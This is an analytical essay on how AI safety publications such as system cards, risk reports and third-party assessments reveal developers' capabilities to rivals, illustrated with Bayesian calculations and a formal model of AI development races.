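# What published AI safety research reveals about a developer's capabilities, and how rivals respond

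## What it means for a safety paper to reveal capabilities

AI developers and governments publish research on the dangers of AI systems, including results of tests for dangerous abilities, descriptions of safeguards, and assessments of overall risk. Much of this work measures what a system can do, so competitors can also learn from it. AI governance researchers disagree about whether such knowledge makes competitors race harder and take more risks.

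Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) contains both kinds of information. It explains why the American developer strengthened protections against misuse for biological weapons when it released a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it added them as a precaution because it could not rule out the need. Opus 4 had clearly beaten an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tried before.

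A rival developer that reads the same safeguards announcement learns, without any leak, that a competitor's model has become distinctly better at biology. It also learns that the competitor thinks the model may be close to a level the competitor has defined as dangerous.

### Safety publications and their readers

A safety publication is any public document whose stated purpose is safety. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer issues with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some are long, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which has more than 300 pages. In a risk report, a developer assesses the danger from all its models together, given the protections around them. A safety framework sets out what a developer will do if its models become dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the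 research organisation METR, lists twelve companies' frameworks.

Governments have also published assessments of AI models. In 2026 the US administration reportedly told its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

Some of this publishing is compulsory. A California law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new one, according to the text reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. Other safety reports go only to officials. The same law requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. In Europe, companies that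 sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a safety report before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm summary BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One reason to distinguish confidential reports from public ones is that they can inform regulators without revealing anything to competitors.

Developers write the public documents for users, regulators, researchers and the general public, and they intend competitors to read them too. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that it looked forward to learning from other companies with similar problems. OpenAI gave a franker reason in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), writing that it shares its findings in system cards "so others can follow our progress".

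A developer's capability frontier is what its best models can do at a given time, including models it hasn't released. A new model does not necessarily advance it. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the company's frontier, but twelve days later it judged that Mythos 5 did.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance in a safety framework, that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a biological or chemical threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold for known weapons, and a higher one for models that could substitute for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Because these definitions are public, a rival can tell fairly precisely what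 a developer means when it says a model has or hasn't reached a threshold.

A state's relative gains are what it gains or loses compared with its rival. If a shared discovery makes two countries safer but also helps the one behind close a gap in capability, the leader has gained in absolute terms but lost in relative ones. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why a leading state may refuse to work with a rival even on safety.

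### Disclosure and proliferation

A rival can learn two different things from a safety paper: how to build a better system, and how good the publisher's systems already are. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a separate term for each. It examines which topics Americans and Chinese could discuss without revealing anything sensitive in "track II" talks, which are unofficial talks between private citizens, here about the risks of advanced AI.

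They use "proliferation" to mean spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. (Dual-use systems have both civilian and military, or beneficial and harmful, applications.) Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes a model easier to steer, which is good for safety but also makes the model more useful, so teaching it to a rival helps the rival build more useful models.

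Unintended capabilities disclosure occurs when information spreads, against a government's intention, about the level of offensive or dual-use AI capability available to its country. Suppose one participant tells the others that a developer has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability. The others learn no technique from this, but they may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the developer's models could plausibly have that ability.

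The two can occur together. Guest and Williams point out that a detailed account of how a developer audits its models might expose facts about the models' design or training data that could help an imitator. But they are different worries with different remedies, and the argument about racing examined below concerns disclosure.

The idea needs some adjustment to apply to published papers as well as private talks. Guest and Williams exclude whatever a government chooses to release, but a system card is a deliberate release, though rivals can still draw inferences from it that the developer didn't intend. The broader term "capability disclosure", without "unintended", therefore fits better. It means the spread of information about how capable a developer's or a country's AI is. Guest and Williams also assume that talks drawing only on published research would disclose little more. That is reasonable,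 since the information is already public, but it leaves open what the research disclosed when it was first published.

### From a document to a more dangerous race

For a safety publication to make a race more dangerous in this way, five things have to happen, each depending on the one before.

1. The document contains information about capability. Sometimes this is explicit. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), mostly a notice to customers that fewer of their questions would trigger a block, the company wrote that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In other cases the reader has to infer it, for example from a new safeguard.

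2. The rival did not already have the information. Developers can try each other's released models and read public test scores, so a system card that confirms what anyone could measure adds little. It adds more about models that outsiders have not seen. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that upcoming models would reach its High threshold in biology, though its current model o3 was still below it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025): he expected some of o3's successors to get there. The first model that OpenAI treated as High, ChatGPT agent, came out in July, as the company recounts in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. A rival thus had about a month's notice. Abilities that the public version of a model blocks are another gap in what outsiders can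 measure. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model, and the version open to everyone has strong safeguards on biology. A competitor with an ordinary subscription will struggle to measure what lies behind them.

3. The rival believes it. There are grounds for belief: the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, observed that safety tests at the frontier are often credible indications of capability as well. There are grounds for doubt too, since a company with customers and investors may like to look powerful. Belief can also overshoot the evidence. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to the weaker protections if further tests showed that they sufficed, and a nervous reader could easily have missed that and concluded that the model had crossed the line.

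4. The rival changes its plans. It might buy more computing power, bring a release forward, shorten its testing, or move staff to a field where it now feels behind. A developer that is already going as fast as its money and chips allow has little left to change, however alarming the news.

5. The change makes the race more dangerous. Guest and Williams describe the usual mechanism. Resources that a developer spends on reducing risk cannot go into capability, and some safety techniques make a system less capable, so a developer under pressure has a reason to cut corners. But a change of plans can go the other way. A rival that reads about Opus 4 and decides to build biological safeguards of its own has also reacted to the disclosure, and the world is safer for it.

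Someone who finds each of these steps plausible can still be too confident in the whole chain. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chain would hold about 17% of the time. The 70% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. Even a low probability would not show that the risk is small, because the harm at the end could be very large and developers publish often.

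A document can also have the opposite effect, if a rival reads and believes it and learns that its fears were exaggerated. Guest and Williams discuss such errors as "capabilities overestimates". A country that overrates its rival races against the rival's apparent level, which is higher than the real one. If a government thinks a competitor is a year ahead when the true gap is three months, an honest test report removes a reason to panic. Accurate knowledge might also calm a race if it reveals a gap so wide that a laggard sees no point in gambling on safety to close it.

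What the rival already believed partly determines which of the two chains operates. If the same government had thought the two sides were level, the same honest report would have been bad news. Guest and Williams speculate that states tend to overestimate their rivals, because security services tend to assume the worst about adversaries. They also give evidence against this. ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, and some observers call AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, a "Sputnik moment" for China, which implies that people there had been underrating AI. Guest and Williams take no firm view on whether more disclosure would make overestimates less likely, which seems right given how little anyone has measured what governments believe about each other's models.

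### The harms, and which to take most seriously

Racing is only one of the harms that Guest and Williams attribute to disclosure. The others concern national security more directly:

- Rivals learn where to compete. If everyone knows that a country leads in AI-enabled cyber defence, its rivals may invest in more sophisticated attacks, or in strategies that avoid cyber operations altogether.
- Rivals learn of weaknesses. If it comes out that the AI systems in a country's critical infrastructure are not robust, an adversary knows what to target.
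- Rivals grow bolder. Uncertainty about a country's military capabilities can hold an adversary back, and disclosure may remove some of it.

Guest and Williams consider these security harms a "significantly more robust" reason for concern than racing, partly because of the uncertainty about overestimates. They add that formal models of technology races give different results on whether disclosure is dangerous and rest on strong assumptions, such as that an AI developer behaves like a single coherent actor maximising its expected utility.

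The ranking is persuasive, within limits. The security harms require fewer steps, because an adversary can do damage by learning of a weak point and attacking it, whatever happens to the pace of AI development. They are also easier for a government to act on, because the country that disclosed the information loses ground to its rival, whereas a more reckless race endangers everyone, including the country that goes faster. But Guest and Williams rank the harms by how solid the case for each is, and they don't settle how large each harm would be. Someone who thinks a careless race could end in catastrophe may reasonably care most about that harm, even though the argument for it is the weakest. Guest and Williams also base their brief on reasoning about unofficial talks between private citizens, and they don't test how a rival company responds to a system card.

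More direct evidence comes from the documents themselves, mathematical models of races, and experiments in which people compete while seeing a rival's position. Nuclear and missile history, the behaviour of AI developers and governments in 2026, and the judgement of experts who decide what to publish are also relevant.

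## What safety publications disclose

An analyst at a rival company can look for evidence of capability in six places in a system card or risk report. The developer states plainly what a model can do in some of them, but elsewhere the analyst has to infer what the developer believes from a decision, such as adding a new safeguard.

| Where the analyst looks | What a rival may conclude | Why that may be wrong |
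|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The model is this good and has improved this fast | The tests may be too easy, or the set-up may favour one company |
| Verdicts on thresholds | The developer thinks the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability | Developers sometimes treat a threshold as reached because they are unsure |
| New safeguards | The model has become dangerous enough to need them | Caution, law or commercial interest can also explain them |
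| Silence where the developer used to report | The news is bad | The developer may have changed its reporting for other reasons |
| Choice of subject | The developer fears what it studies | Laws and safety frameworks fix much of the list |
| Facts given in passing about computing power, unreleased models and internal use | How the developer makes progress and what it is holding back | One figure can fit several explanations |

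### Test scores and threshold verdicts

Benchmark scores need the least interpretation. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, Anthropic reported "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic also rates its models on AECI, its internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. A reader can fit a trend line to the ratings of successive models and see which ones rise above it.

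*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from its estimate of the jump to Mythos Preview. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 only about one point above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or roughly a month ahead of schedule. One commenter took this to mean that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve its other models. The published score also fits another possibility the commenter raised, that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the outputs of Mythos Preview, in which case the stronger model had kept the trend going.

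Scores also become less informative as models approach full marks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete, could establish only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of its existing tests. Such a result gives rivals only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The Chinese site 53AI reprinted the essay in Chinese and English.

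Developers combine the results of many tests into one judgement about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also judged that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and was not close to replacing the company's own researchers. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 too, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

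A rival can learn more from the hedges in Anthropic's verdicts than from the yes or no, which alone would suggest that little changed between June and November. In June, Anthropic described its negative CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A careful analyst would conclude that the higher threshold was near, and would look for signs of the same doubt in later cards. A negative verdict is weaker evidence about the next model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), thezvi agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

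Anthropic has also made its verdicts less clear-cut. The safety framework it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of the Mythos Preview card. Mythos Preview had nearly saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on judgement. Rivals therefore have more prose to interpret and fewer clear thresholds to compare from one card to the next.

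### Safeguards and silence as evidence

A new test can hint at a new ability. Guest and Williams point out that a sudden tightening of precautions can similarly suggest that a developer believes its systems now pose much higher risks. They add that announcing the change reveals nothing extra if outsiders would have noticed it anyway. But outsiders would struggle to notice tighter security around a model's weights (the learned numbers that encode its abilities) or new limits on how the developer's staff may use the model.

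Anthropic made an unusually direct disclosure in June 2026, when it announced measures to make Claude less helpful to people building frontier language models, for instance with designing AI chips or training systems. The announcement, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gave the reason that recent models can accelerate their own development. Even competitors that had never tried Claude on such work could now learn that Anthropic thought its help worth withholding. Commercial interest may partly explain the decision, since Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

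Anthropic first planned to apply this safeguard invisibly, by altering users' requests or steering the model's internal activity without telling them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a hostile reaction. Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog. Under the hidden version, a rival testing Fable 5 on AI research would have got a poor result without knowing that a safeguard had caused it. Under the revised version, users can see when an older model takes over, so a competitor can work out which requests trigger the safeguard with enough testing.

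How far should a new safeguard shift a rival's beliefs? That depends on how readily the developer adopts safeguards it does not need. The following numbers are invented. A rival starts with a 30% estimate that a new model has crossed a certain threshold. It thinks the developer would adopt a certain safeguard with probability 0.9 if the model had crossed, and 0.3 if it had not. When the developer announces the safeguard, Bayes' rule gives:

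(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

Now make the developer more cautious, so that it would adopt the safeguard with probability 0.6 even if the model had not crossed:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

The same announcement raises the estimate by nine points for the more cautious developer and by 26 for the other. A developer known for acting early therefore reveals less each time it announces a safeguard. Anthropic acted like the more cautious developer in 2025, when it added safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Outsiders can't easily verify a reputation for caution, though, because they can't count the safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary.

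The absence of the safeguard is also evidence. Under the first set of numbers, a rival who sees that the developer has not adopted it should cut the estimate from 30% to about 6%. The rise and the fall cancel out when each is weighted by its probability. So a rival who expects a document to be alarming before knowing what is in it is making a mistake.

Silence can be more alarming than a safeguard. Keep the 30% starting point, and suppose that the developer publishes an all-clear with probability 0.8 if the model has not crossed the threshold, and never if it has. If no all-clear appears, the estimate becomes:

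0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 68%

The silence is so informative because the developer is usually open. If it published all-clears only a fifth of the time, the same silence would move the estimate to just 35%. A company that has reassured the public about several models in a row can, in effect, no longer stay silent about the next one without drawing attention. Physicists faced a similar problem when they stopped publishing on nuclear fission between 1940 and 1942.

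Real silences are harder to interpret because they have competing explanations. The US administration's reported order to its testing body to stop publishing assessments applies to every model, so it reveals almost nothing about any particular one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more relevant example. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

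新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at roughly 29 points a year instead of 15. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. The article points out to its Chinese readers that the public version leaves out the evidence for that conclusion. A competitor could reasonably suspect that the missing evidence concerned better methods, and that Anthropic thought those methods worth copying.

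In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, although the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. By November, Anthropic had a great deal to remove. Its research may have become more sensitive, but METR also looked much deeper the second time, using internal data and staff interviews, and would have come across more secrets in any case.

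### What developers study and what they mention in passing

Guest and Williams warn that even a choice of subject can be revealing. If one side in unofficial talks mainly describes catastrophes that begin with cyberattacks, the other may conclude that the first has seen evidence of better cyber capabilities. Readers of safety reports can draw similar inferences from the space given to each risk, but length is a poor guide. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to its central assessment of harmful manipulation and two to the corresponding one for cyberattacks. A suspicious reader might infer that Google had found something worrying about persuasion, but a study of persuasion may take longer to explain than a test of hacking.

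A developer's choice to take up a new subject is better evidence of what it takes seriously than a long chapter on a subject it has to cover. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. Anthropic also published its current figures for these measures. Regardless of the figures, a rival can infer from the choice of measures that Anthropic takes the automation of its own research seriously enough to monitor it.

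Google's report on the same concern also discloses facts about the company. Google saw no significant acceleration in AI research from start to finish, though it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

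A competitor could use Argon for months without learning any of this. The report was good news for any competitor who feared that Google's AI was already improving itself at a rapidly accelerating pace. It also gave competitors a practical hint, since Google attributed its unusually good score to things that other large companies can buy.

About six weeks after the report's reassurance, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Perhaps the situation had changed since October. He may also have meant something looser than the report's "end-to-end acceleration", because AI can be a major factor in progress without making the whole process much faster.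 A rival trying to judge Google's pace has to decide whether to rely on the careful report or the newer interview.

System cards contain smaller facts of the same kind. According to *Section 1* of the online summary, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A rival could assume a similar delay for later models and estimate how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones, though a single case is weak evidence for that assumption.

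On 4 December 2026, Anthropic made some of that guesswork unnecessary by publishing its pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had published OpenAI's curve in November and proposed that companies use loss to set limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Both companies therefore published their curves for safety reasons.

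Journalists at the Chinese outlet known in English as Synced read the charts as a competitor might. The headline of 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which came out within hours, announces the exposure of three generations of very strong internal models. The article lists their scores next to those of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
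|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model, the strongest that Anthropic was using internally, was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or nearly three months of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year. A rival could not have measured this gap by testing the public model. OpenAI's curve also includes an unreleased November model, which had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for the released GPT-6.2 Astra.

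Comparisons based on these figures can be unreliable. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the AECI gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, may partly reflect this difference in set-up. Loss can be misleading even for comparing one company's models, because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on AECI, 137 against 149.

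### How well outsiders read the documents

Kaplan's article also revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the capability frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the figure, which was arguably bigger news than the loss curve. California and New York both use 10^26 operations in deciding which models their AI safety laws cover.

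Estimates of this kind rest on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's published data-centre power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard AI chip. For Anthropic, it estimates only that the company probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. But a company's total stock of chips does not show how much of it was used to train one model, which is the quantity Kaplan disclosed.

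Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on LessWrong, was one of those who had guessed too high. He had put the original training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he cut his estimate of the computing power from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to about 25,000, and his estimate of the model's active size from 650 billion parameters to about 450 billion. He also noticed that Anthropic had worded its statement carefully, since "most" of the models released in 2026 could exclude the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's single sentence therefore let an informed reader correct several estimates but left open the ones a rival would care about most.

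The disclosure does not fit neatly into the distinction between capability disclosure and proliferation. Anthropic gave no recipe, but it did tell companies with fewer chips that a recipe exists. backslashN feared this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged a competitive downside but thought the issue had become too important to keep the figures secret, partly because a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models.

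Forecasters erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project publishes predictions about when AI will automate AI research. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings implied it already was. The figure follows roughly from METR's two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for about 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

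The two errors suggest that outsiders gave computing power too much credit for Anthropic's progress and better methods too little, though this inference is tentative because different people made the errors. Such a misjudgment would affect how rivals race, since a rival who thinks a competitor leads because of its chips will try to buy chips, while one who thinks it leads because AI is doing the research may hurry to automate its own research.

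The forecasters moved their main forecast much earlier. It concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, but they also used other disclosures. They got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's published graph of how far it had automated different research tasks, and mid-2028 by extending workers' own reports of how much AI helped them.

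The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem. METR called the 80% a guess. According to 新智元, other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Lifland and colleagues could not examine the evidence that Anthropic had removed, and their results also depended on which speed-up estimates they used. When they adjusted their model to match the estimated speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, but adding an estimate of 1.2 for May moved that date later.

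When a developer publishes the definition of a threshold, outsiders can also judge whether it has been crossed, sometimes before the developer does. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Its safety framework defines this as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared that definition with METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so a rival's analyst could have made the same comparison.

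METR published on 5 November, Cotra responded the next day, the new forecasts came out on 10 November, and 新智元's article followed on 12 November. Within a week, Chinese readers had the main estimate, METR's warning that part of it was a guess, and an account of the redactions, so language is evidently not much of a barrier to this kind of information.

### What American and Chinese developers publish

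The leading American developers write at length about how dangerous their models might be, but much less about how they build them. Anthropic published a long card for Mythos 5 but did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods, as the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* noted.

Some Chinese developers disclose far more about their models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek also released the weights for anyone to download. Anyone can use the published figures to estimate the computation used in training. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Outsiders had to wait for an executive to disclose even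 a rough upper limit for Claude.

DeepSeek disclosed less about safety. When it published its reasoning model R1 in *Nature* in 2025, it rated the model's safety as moderate and comparable to a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That rating mostly concerns how the model responds to harmful requests and does not establish whether it can help build a weapon. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, came closer to the American format with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested models from several developers against "yellow" and "red" lines and found that none had crossed a red one. In 2024, Guest and Williams noted repeated warnings of catastrophic risks from senior people at American AI companies and said they knew of fewer from senior people at Chinese ones.

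A handful of documents from 2024 and 2025 suggest that American and Chinese readers learn different things from each other's publications, though they can't settle how Chinese companies in general report today. American safety publications mostly disclose capabilities, by giving Chinese readers verdicts, worries and some facts about internal progress. Chinese technical reports and open weights mostly proliferate capabilities, by giving American readers working methods and a model they can test as they like, without its safeguards if necessary. American readers learn less about what a Chinese company has not released, and they can't infer much from its silence. A company that seldom publishes all-clears resembles the developer in the example above whose silence moved the estimate only to 35%.

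### Where the new information lies

Safety publications may reveal new information only about unreleased models and internal use, since competitors can test everything else. Anthropic made a similar argument in *When AI builds itself*, writing that public benchmarks show a good deal about what AI systems can do, but that seeing how far those systems are speeding up AI development requires evidence from inside AI companies.

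Most of the examples concern models that developers were using or testing internally. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving was among the largest surprises for informed readers in late 2026, and the three internal models on Kaplan's charts were news to everyone outside the company. Google's account of who writes its code also concerned internal use, as did, in part, the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, which they had found while testing unreleased models. Some internal models may never be released. Google trains models on its own private code and can't release them, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, so outsiders will learn about their abilities only from Google or through a leak.

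Two kinds of disclosure do not fit the hypothesis. Kaplan's figure for training compute mainly concerned models that customers had been using for months, yet it still corrected estimates by people who study the subject closely. The verdicts on biological abilities also concern released models, but safeguards hide those abilities from ordinary customers. A more accurate hypothesis is that the new information concerns whatever outsiders can't measure for themselves. Most of that is about unreleased models and internal use, and the rest is about training inputs and the abilities behind safeguards.

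The most revealing documents were often an executive's essay on how to slow AI development, an assessment by outsiders with special access, or a chapter on automated research, rather than ordinary system cards. Their main purpose was to help the public and governments judge how fast the technology is moving, and the facts most useful for that are often the ones a competitor would most like to have.

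If the developer later releases the model, the competitor's advantage is temporary, because users can then measure the model's capabilities. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and the November model was about three months of progress ahead of Fable 5.2. If those gaps are typical, a disclosure about an unreleased model gives a rival weeks or a few months of warning. That is enough time to move staff or bring a release forward, but probably not to build a data centre.

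## A race model in which more information raises risk

A developer that learns how far behind a rival it is may cut corners to catch up, or give up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this choice as a simple mathematical game. They concluded that the more competitors know about each other's capabilities, and about their own, the greater the danger of an AI disaster. Several later models of AI races build on theirs. The 2013 report's formulas support a narrower conclusion, because in some races public knowledge of capabilities makes disaster less likely.

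### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

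A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

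The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If µ is 2, the best possible team starts 2 points ahead of the worst, which can't catch up by dropping precautions alone. If µ is 0.5, any team that takes no precautions will beat any team that takes full ones.

In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and their model includes this one as a limiting case.

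### How much safety each team chooses

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for a Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They are all in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning gives it s, whereas a rival's win would give it (1 − e)s, so the extra chance is worth ε × es/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n. Since safety cannot exceed 1, this gives:

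s = min(1, µ/(en))

With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. The stronger teams choose more safety, though never so much that they lose their lead, and the most capable team always wins. Trimming safety now costs a weak team less than a strong one. The weak team was unlikely to win anyway, so it seldom has to live with the extra risk. For two teams, the gain and the cost balance when es = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line solves this equation, s = x/(1 + e). For any number of teams:

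s(x) = min(1, x/(en − e + 1))

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what its victory would be worth. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to challenge as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, or in other words as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses the most safety it can without inviting a challenge:

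s = min(1, Δ/e)

The second team never wins in this equilibrium, but it still increases risk. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the second team's safety in the limiting case is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. At full enmity, the second team takes no precautions, and the leader has to give up most of its own safety to stay ahead if the gap is small.

### Disaster risk with two teams

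The overall risk of disaster is the winner's 1 − s, averaged over all the capabilities that chance might hand out. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues reduce to these:

- **No information:** 1 − µ/(2e) if µ is below 2e, and 0 otherwise.
- **Private information:** 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) otherwise.
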